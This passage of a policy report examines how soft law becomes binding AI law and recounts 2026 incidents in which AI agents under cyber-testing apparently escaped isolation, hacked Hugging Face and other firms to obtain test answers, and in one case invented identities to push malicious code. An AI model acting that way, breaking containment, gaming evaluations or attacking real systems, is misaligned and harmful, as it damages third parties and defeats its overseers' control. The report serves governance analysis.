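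The United States wanted world trade rules to open foreign markets to its films and television, while the EU wanted to protect European culture. European governments adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity in December 2000. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a worldwide declaration in November 2001 and a convention in October 2005, which only the United States and Israel opposed. The convention entered into force in March 2007, a little over six years after the first declaration. Soft law did lead to hard law here, but the convention was mainly meant to counter trade law, and it creates few real duties and no binding way to settle disputes.

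Hard law can also keep soft law from becoming binding. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The EU relied on this precautionary principle to defend its restrictions on hormone-treated meat and genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization. The United States objected, and in both cases the trade judges declined to decide whether the principle had become binding international law.

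Trade law could limit AI rules too. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, bars the three governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it in their countries. A regulator can still ask for the code in a specific investigation, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before release could break the agreement.

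States also disagree about AI in the way that Shaffer and Pollack describe. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Since the main powers did not agree on even a voluntary text, a binding one is unlikely to follow soon.

### How a ready-made text changes politics at home

Once an international text exists, politicians and regulators can use it in domestic policy disputes. In *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*, Newman and Posner studied how this happened in the EU in the late 1990s and early 2000s. European policymakers agreed they had to catch up with the United States in financial regulation but disagreed about how. Copying American rules would have looked like giving up control, and the reformers' opponents had no finished alternative.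 International networks of regulators had already published non-binding standards, so the reformers could present those as a neutral solution.

This brought European policy closer to American policy, and Newman and Posner suggest that the close cooperation contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Countries without frontier AI developers may likewise copy whichever text is ready first, including its mistakes.

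Soft law can also change who lobbies. *Structuring transnational interests* (Newman and Posner, 2016) examines the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association that once struggled and had no regulatory agenda. As bank supervisors wrote more international standards, it became the finance industry's most influential advocate. AI companies that help write voluntary rules now may similarly be better organised when legislators start writing binding ones.

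### How long hardening has taken

The table shows how long it took to get from a soft text to a binding rule in several cases.

| Subject | Soft text | Binding rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in Europe | OECD guidelines, September 1980 | EU directive, October 1995 | 15 years |
| Personal data in the United States | The same guidelines | No general federal law by 2022 | None after 42 years |
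| Exports of hazardous chemicals | UN pesticide code, November 1985 | Rotterdam Convention, adopted September 1998, in force February 2004 | 13 years to adoption, 18 to entry into force |
| Recombinant DNA in the United States | Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | Conditions on research funding, June 1976, but no general federal law | 16 months to the funding conditions |
| Cultural diversity | European declaration, December 2000 | UNESCO convention, in force March 2007 | 6 years |
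| Definition of AI | OECD principles, May 2019 | US statute, January 2021 | 19 months |

### Privacy: one text, two outcomes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted privacy guidelines in September 1980. The guidelines set out eight principles, including that an organisation should collect personal data lawfully, keep it accurate and say what it is for. According to ISW Legal's *The Process*, the EU based both its 1995 data protection directive and the directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on these principles.

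The principles are similar, but some privacy laws came before the guidelines, and the later ones mainly had other causes. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, Sweden in 1973, and West Germany and France by 1978. According to the OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*, governments wanted the guidelines partly because they feared that restrictions on the flow of information would harm the world economy. The Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty for signature in January 1981, and according to the EU directive's preamble, the directive builds on that treaty.

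The EU acted because differences between national laws were hindering its single market. In 1989, for example, the French data protection authority let Fiat send staff records to Italy, which had no data protection law, only after Fiat's Italian head office agreed by contract to protect them. The European Commission proposed a directive in 1990. The EU adopted it in October 1995, and member states had three years to put it into national law. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, almost 38 years after the OECD guidelines.

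The United States had accepted the same guidelines but had no national authority that could block data transfers. By 2022, major attempts to pass a general privacy law had been failing in Congress for at least a dozen years, according to an essay by the Technology Liberation Front. The essay, which defends soft law, argues that professional standards and company privacy officers helped fill the gap. Still, the contrast with Europe suggests that the guidelines supplied useful wording but little of the pressure to make it binding.

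A review that the OECD began in 2018 found that the guidelines were still relevant and described them as technology-neutral. They set out an organisation's duties to the people whose data it holds, whatever kind of computer it uses.

### Hazardous chemicals: a trial run before the treaty

In the early 1980s, a company could export a pesticide that its own government had banned, and the importing country might never find out about the ban. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in November 1985, and the UN Environment Programme adopted guidelines on trade in chemicals in June 1987. Both relied on exporting countries to share information about the chemicals they had banned or severely restricted.

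Developing countries and campaign groups wanted importing governments to be able to refuse a shipment. Negotiators had removed this idea from the 1985 code, but both organisations added it in 1989. Under the new procedure, a government received information about each listed chemical and decided whether to allow imports. Exporting governments were supposed to make sure their companies respected the decision.

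More than 150 countries eventually took part in the voluntary procedure. The EU made it binding on its own exporters in 1992. At the Rio summit that June, governments aimed for full participation by 2000, if possible under binding rules. Formal treaty talks began in March 1996, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. They kept using the voluntary procedure until the convention entered into force in February 2004.

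Here the soft first step probably helped. Negotiators worked with a procedure officials had used for years, and importing countries had some protection in the meantime. Goldstein and colleagues cite the case as an example of voluntary guidelines turning into binding treaties.

A drawback of the binding version is that members can add a chemical to the convention's list only by consensus. A few governments have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, since 2006, and it was still unlisted after the members' 2025 meeting. A similar rule in an AI treaty would let a few countries keep a newly discovered danger off its list for decades.

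### Recombinant DNA: rules attached to money

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments because the work might create dangerous microbes. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that most of the experiments resume, with stricter containment for the riskier ones.

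The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, published guidelines 16 months later, in June 1976. The guidelines were not law, but scientists who broke them could lose their grants. In 1981 the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

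Private companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject, many of which would have covered companies, but passed none. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978.

Other governments did adopt binding rules. In February 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, required all laboratories to follow the guidelines. In 1978, the United Kingdom made it compulsory to notify the authorities of such experiments.

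This case shows that a soft rule can work well without becoming a general law. A strict statute, had one been passed in 1977, might have kept unnecessary restrictions in place long after the NIH dropped its own. But the NIH could act quickly because it paid for much of the research. Private investors and customers pay for most work on frontier AI models, so no public funder has similar power over developers. Governments could still attach conditions when they buy AI systems or provide computing power.

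In the Carnegie Council article, Marchant describes another possible source of pressure. When principles become well established in an industry, courts can hold a company liable for harm that results from ignoring them, and insurers can refuse to cover that liability. This would still require an injury, a lawsuit and a standard that most of the industry accepts.

### From the OECD's AI principles to AI law

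In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD's principles on AI. Under the principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and be transparent, safe and accountable. They came with a definition of an AI system, which legislators have copied more directly than any other part.

The 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. Congress used nearly the same words in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. In April 2021, the European Commission borrowed from the definition for its AI Act proposal but added a list of programming techniques.

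The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly so that the EU could use it. The new version covers systems whose objectives nobody has stated explicitly, and adds "content" to the list of outputs. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month later and adopted most of the new wording, without the list of techniques. The Council of Europe's AI convention followed in May 2024, and California's SB 53 used similar wording in September 2025.

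A definition is easy to turn from soft law into hard law. Guzman and Meyer explain that soft law works well when governments mainly need to choose the same option and have little reason to depart from it afterwards. A shared definition means companies don't have to check whether "AI" means something different in each country, and it leaves almost nobody worse off.

The OECD's AI principles have influenced law less directly than its definition of an AI system. A principle such as "accountability" doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what fine a regulator should impose. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems draw more on older EU product safety law, which required risk management, technical documents and checks before sale. The spread of the definition is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the OECD's text is becoming law.

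Copying the definition into a US statute also made it harder to update. The OECD revised its own text in 2023, but the statute kept the 2019 wording because only Congress could change it.

Company safety frameworks went from the first voluntary policies in 2023 to a requirement in California law in about two years. That is fast, but each company still writes its own framework, so the law requires one without settling how strict it must be.

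### A survey of 634 soft law programmes

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez conducted the largest survey of early AI soft law. They found 634 programmes published by the end of 2019, including government strategies, company principles and technical standards, and sorted them using up to 107 variables and themes.

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes a survey of 634 soft law programmes. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019, and the public sector had created 36%. *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the same survey, reports that 54% were recommendations or strategies and 25% were sets of principles. Only 12 were voluntary bans or moratoria.

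About 30% of the soft law programs have some public mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure may overstate how many are enforced, because it includes internal measures such as staff training and committees as well as checks by outsiders. A company that appoints an ethics committee may still ignore its advice.

The survey is now mainly useful as history, since it ends almost three years before ChatGPT. It also doesn't show how often soft law becomes hard law, because it recorded what each programme contained and not what happened to it later. Of the 158 sets of principles in the database, the OECD's AI principles are among the few that people still discuss, largely because legislators borrowed from them.

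### Why the successful cases mislead

Published case studies can overstate how often soft law becomes hard law if successes are studied more than failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments publish 100 voluntary texts and ten become law. If historians write about eight of those ten and only two of the other 90, a reader might conclude that 80% of soft law hardens when the true figure is 10%. Biased selection of cases is a real problem in this field. Shaffer and Pollack argue that much of the research on how soft and hard law support each other draws on cases in which the United States and the EU already agreed.

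Even when hard law follows soft law, the soft law may not have caused it. Governments that already want a treaty often start with guidelines because guidelines are quicker to write. The treaty might have come anyway, perhaps a little later or with worse wording.

Some soft law exists to prevent hard law. *Soft law 2.0* lists avoiding stricter regulation as one of the main reasons companies take part in it, and gives video game ratings as an example. US senators held hearings on violent games in December 1993 and proposed a law two months later. The industry launched its own ratings in 1994, and Congress dropped the bill.

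### When a soft first step helped or delayed the law

Soft law was most useful as a first step when people put it into practice before it became binding. Importing countries had used the chemicals procedure for years, so treaty negotiators could see how it worked. Legislators can learn much less from a declaration with no steps to carry out. AI companies' safety frameworks could serve as a trial of this kind if outsiders can see how the companies apply them.

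Soft law also became hard law more easily when somebody with legal power needed an answer. The EU needed common privacy rules for its single market, and the English judge who relied on the UK cryptoasset statement had to decide who owned some stolen bitcoins. Most voluntary AI texts have no such institution waiting to use them. Agreement was also easier when few people had to give anything up, as with the definition of AI.

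Soft law has delayed binding rules when governments waited to see whether companies would volunteer. In January 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to report voluntarily on nanomaterials, which are substances engineered at an extremely small scale. The next year, it estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. The EPA did not adopt a binding reporting rule until January 2017.

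The voluntary programme lasted two of those nine years, so most of the delay came afterwards, while the agency prepared and adopted the rule. If the agency had drafted the rule while the programme was running, it could have acted much sooner once it saw how few companies had taken part.

Defenders of soft law reply that a voluntary rule doesn't delay a law that would never have passed. The Technology Liberation Front points out that Congress repeatedly failed to pass a law on driverless cars despite broad support from both parties. This is a good reason to have voluntary rules where legislators are stuck, but a weaker reason to stop working on the law.

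## What did each body do after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

AI companies stopped tests and published accounts of the 2026 break-ins within days. Members of the US Congress wrote letters within two weeks, and California sued OpenAI after almost four months. In early December, the European Commission was still deciding whether to open formal investigations.

### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and blocked their access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test.

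Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know whose agent it was. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and for five days believed it was the victim of a crime. On 21 July OpenAI said the models behind the attack were its own.

Other companies then found or confirmed similar cases. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Meta confirmed a break-in on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three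 companies in May. Willison (2026) quotes a report that the testing company Irregular ran the Gemini test and was also involved in the other AI companies' incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that targeted real people and organisations during a test in late July. One agent invented fake identities to persuade a software project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. AISI found no resulting harm.

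The damage at Hugging Face was limited. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

### Who acted, and when

The table counts from 21 July, when the public learned that a developer's own models had escaped its control. Counting from Hugging Face's announcement would add five days.

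| Date in 2026 | Days | Who acted | Response | Evidence that the break-ins caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Anthropic | Began searching past tests and stopped cyber tests | Strong: Anthropic gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason |
| 28 July | 7 | AISI | Stopped its own test | Strong, but the cause was its own incident |
| 31 July | 10 | House Democrats | Asked OpenAI for a briefing | Strong: their letter is about the break-in |
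| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI | Published a full report and new safeguards | Strong for the report, mixed for the safeguards |
| 10 September | 51 | US Senate subcommittee | Was investigating OpenAI, Axios reported | Mixed: its letter also cites researchers' warnings |
| 29 September | 70 | Advocacy group | Sued OpenAI | Strong: the complaint is about the break-in |
| 29 September | 70 | White House | Signed an accord with AI companies | Weak: only the timing |
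| 14 October | 85 | European Commission | Said it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong for the questions, but its powers were already due |
| 16 November | 118 | California | Had sued OpenAI, The Next Web reported | Strong: the suit is about the break-in |
| 4 December | 136 | European Commission | Was preparing formal investigations, Bloomberg reported | Strong: they concern the break-ins |

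These times come from a single episode, in which the companies could end the immediate danger by stopping a test. That would not have worked against downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Governments might have acted faster if an agent had shut down a hospital.

The timeline also covers only the break-ins that somebody found. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, which dated from January. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that six research groups said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other websites that nobody had disclosed.

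### Companies acted fast once they noticed

Anthropic found its first three cases within a day of starting to look. On 27 July it told the two affected organisations it could reach, and neither had noticed anything. By 31 August it had built a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to check that the models are properly isolated before each test, and to monitor the tests.

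In April, before its response to the break-ins, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this work separately from that response. This makes its account of cause and effect more believable, since the company could have presented all of its security work as a response.

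OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards partly to the break-in and partly to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, so OpenAI might have introduced some of them even without the break-in.

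Both companies were much slower to notice the problem. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the company made a public disclosure. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. Its two-day response time becomes about six months if it is measured from that first break-in.

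### Testers depended on access

AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of the alarm and told the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons. It published its account a week later. Its own security monitoring raised the alarm, so AISI would probably have acted just as quickly without OpenAI's disclosure. It admits that it did not reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

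Outside investigators could start only when a company gave them access. OpenAI was working with METR and Redwood Research by 29 July, and they published their findings on 26 August. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR on 30 July but did not announce a signed agreement until September. Anthropic initially gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allowed its own employees to share confidential information with METR.

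### Congress asked questions first

Congress's quickest response was to send letters. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July. Two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a detailed timeline and asked whether it had told any federal agency. Her letter gave Meta a month to answer (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

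A letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to hand over evidence. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members in demanding more information from OpenAI, including why it had not released its logs (Office of Representative Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter, published by his office, Casar called the reply insufficient because the logs were still missing.

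A Republican-led Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI by 10 September. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley's letter, which also mentions AI researchers' warnings of existential risk. The break-in was therefore not the only reason for the investigation.

Members of Congress also proposed new laws quickly. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models, according to an article published by Representative Lieu's office. A separate bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. The audit bill includes a system for accrediting auditors and a new federal post, so the six members had probably begun drafting it before July. The break-in may have influenced the timing of their announcement more than the bill's contents.

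### The White House had already intervened

The White House was monitoring the incident in July, but its clearest intervention came earlier. On 12 June the administration suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The US government could therefore restrict a model abruptly, even though no agency licenses models before release.

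The legal basis for such restrictions was unclear. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced that five senators had written to the administration on 4 August about its unpredictable oversight. CyberScoop reported that the senators asked which legal powers the administration would use to restrict models and which agencies would decide. It also reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI about the break-in.

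President Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The break-ins may have made the companies more willing to sign, but the timing is weak evidence of that because the administration had already set up a voluntary review of new models in June.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

The European Commission could start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its AI Office first looked at what OpenAI and Anthropic had published voluntarily, found it insufficient and then sent both companies questions, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, revealed this at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying that the questions covered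 security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

The Commission questioned these two companies because of the break-ins, but its power to enforce the rules began on a date legislators had set two years earlier. If the same break-ins had happened in July 2025, the Commission would have had to wait a year to enforce the rules.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption favours the companies, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, and Anthropic's tests were of a kind it runs before release.

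There are also good arguments against applying the exemption. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that arise while they develop a model, which would mean little if all development were exempt. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. However, that phrase was written for planned trials, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan for their models to reach real companies.

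The exemption seems least likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI distinguished it from the "pre-release" model, so it was apparently already on the market. If the exemption covers the other models, the Act would not apply to tests of a new model while only its developer has it, which is when outsiders most need to know what it can do.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the decision may slip into January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

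### Did anyone have to report the break-ins?

Two existing laws required AI developers to report certain serious incidents, but neither clearly covered the break-ins. The AI Act's reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but whether it covered them depends partly on the research exemption.

California's SB 53 was also in force. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model, but only if that causes death or injury. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the break-ins probably fell outside this definition. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027, and the federal disclosure duties Blunt Rochester calls for in her letter did not yet exist.

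OpenAI made a public disclosure one day after it connected its models to the attack, and Anthropic did so six days after it found its first cases. Both beat California's usual 15-day deadline. But the companies chose what to publish, so Casar was still asking for the logs in the autumn.

### Lawsuits relied on older laws

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group accuses the company of breaking the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

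To hold OpenAI responsible for its agents, the group's complaint relies on a law that California passed before the break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Since 1 January 2026, the law has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

California later sued OpenAI, which objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Hugging Face has decided not to sue for now, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants Congress to change the law.

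Federal law is less certain. On 3 August, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asked whether a company could be liable under the main US hacking law when the intruder is an autonomous agent. That law requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court had considered how to judge intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. In the UK, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the 1990 computer misuse law may not cover a company that was merely careless.

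### Professional guidance and treaty talks

On 19 July, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published advice on attacks by AI agents in *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026). This was three days after Hugging Face's announcement and a day before OpenAI connected its models to the attack. The association could help defenders before anyone knew who was responsible, but nobody has to follow its advice.

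The UN decided in November to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but governments had set that deadline in 2023, so the decision is not evidence of a treaty response to the break-ins. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on Meta's case, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), but an AI system wrote the summary, and the entry carries a warning that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views.

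### Who should act next time?

Scholars met at Harvard Law School in November to discuss how government should respond to the Hugging Face attack, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). Others had published their answers before the meeting.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) warned that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. *AI Governance* (Cahoon and Sparacino, 2026) summarises the argument of David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University, who also saw a governance failure rather than rogue AI. He concluded that testing needs outside oversight because voluntary self-regulation isn't enough.

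Both wrote in July, and later evidence suggests that the models' behaviour was part of the problem. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away signs that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the most worrying case with clearer signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Better isolation would have prevented these break-ins, but a regulator that checked only isolation would miss the models' recklessness.

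Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wants outsiders to see how companies use their most advanced models internally. In Fortune (2026), she suggests that companies start by running their pre-release tests on their best internal model every few months. She also points to the resident examiners that financial regulators assign to large banks. Examiners at OpenAI might have learned about the unauthorised internet access in May if staff had shown them the evidence and they had understood it.

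## Can slow bodies be made ready in advance?

Governance bodies can do some of their slowest work before they need a rule. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. But they had given little thought to a lockdown, so ministers imposed the first one under a 1984 law instead.

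Lawmakers have four main ways to prepare: standby rules, triggers, reserve powers, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

### Four ways to do the slow steps early

A standby rule is drafted before it is needed. The US courts' emergency rule, Civil Rule 87, is one example, and draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes could become another. Congress has also used standby rules to make a regulator act faster. In November 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste that companies wanted to bury. If the agency had no standard for a listed waste by 8 May 1990, burying that waste would automatically be banned. This gave industry a reason to want the standards, and the agency finished the last set on the day of the deadline. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes the same approach for AI.

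The main weakness of a standby rule is that whoever writes it has to guess what the emergency will look like, as the influenza bill showed. Legislators can also postpone an automatic deadline when it gets close.

A trigger saves the time a body would spend deciding whether to act, because the decision depends only on a measurement. A trigger fails when the measurement no longer tracks the danger, as is happening with the EU's threshold for computing power.

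A reserve power lets a minister or regulator make binding rules later, within limits that the legislature sets now. A 1984 British public health law, updated in 2008, let ministers make urgent rules first and ask Parliament for approval afterwards. England's first lockdown took legal effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not approve it until 4 May. Reserve powers most often fail because there are too few people to use them. Days before the European Commission's powers over AI developers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

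An expiry date, or sunset clause, makes it easier to act on weak evidence, because a mistaken law will end by itself. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend sunset clauses for any AI statute, because supporters of a rule then have to show that it works. They also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the regulator has the staff and tests to enforce it. They doubt that American legislators will use either, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

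Laws with expiry dates can lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A temporary US programme that began in 2007 required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, and Congress kept extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another extension, but one senator blocked it and the programme ended.

### How the EU's computing threshold works

The AI Act's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is a trigger already in force. It works as follows.

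1. The measurement is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.
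2. The developer does the measuring. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.
3. The law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting apply. Testing includes attacking the model to find weaknesses, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Training and sales can continue.
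4. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities don't make it a systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission decides. It can also put a model below the threshold into the same category.

A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so the duties don't depend on anyone first discovering a dangerous ability. The count also includes later stages of training, such as fine-tuning. The Commission can now demand documents, but it still depends on the developer to count honestly.

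### Why the threshold is going out of date

The threshold reflects the technology of 2023 and now covers many models that are not at the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. A small evaluation team would then have to divide its attention among them.

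It can also miss capable models, because it ignores computing done after release. If a model solves a hard problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a program can recognise the correct answer, the model becomes much more useful without more training. Letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers has a similar effect, and Bengio and colleagues found particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science.

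*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold with a revoked US order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none imposed any duty based on the computing done when a model is used. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference with more computing when it runs.

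California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than that, and many used considerably less, according to figures Anthropic published in December, as reported by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter on the post cautioned that "most" could leave out the largest models, such as Mythos. Still, a threshold of 10²⁶ probably excludes some models that advanced the frontier, while 10²⁵ includes many that did not.

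Thresholds based on money can become outdated even faster. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point to California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill would have counted only the cost of training.

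Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define "frontier model", because a regulator can update a definition faster than a legislature can. The EU's experience suggests that the regulator may not do so. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the year's priorities, but in April the Commission had still not committed to a change. Dickinson uses the term "ossification" for a similar problem in US agencies, where procedures pile up until officials avoid updating their rules at all.

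A different measurement might help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model, however much computing it took. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out what models later learn through reinforcement learning. Loss would also miss gains from giving a model more computing power when it is used.

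Regulators could instead watch how people use models. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control use, and found that companies already sell or run the basic technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade it. Ansari wrote in an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that training and use may become hard to tell apart.

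Training compute is therefore most useful as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should test. The test results can then trigger the expensive duties. This would make the trigger more accurate, but it would require much better tests, and even Anthropic no longer fixes its own tests in advance.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare to regulate without yet imposing strict rules. They call this strategy radical optionality, and it depends on four assumptions:

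1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years. This means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm or good will come of them, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
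4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

If these are true, they argue, governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing. Most of what they want concerns information and people:

- Companies would send a federal agency confidential reports on their most advanced models and publish less sensitive information. Auditors would later check both the companies' safety plans and whether they follow them. Under an abandoned US rule, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months.
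- Employees could report serious dangers to the government even when nobody has broken a law. California protects only some staff in this way.
- Governments would test models themselves, pay for independent testers, and set voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft.
- Agencies would hire more experts than they need now, and could keep a "reserve corps" from private companies to call on in an emergency.

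They also favour rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs, and they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has agreed on something to replace them.

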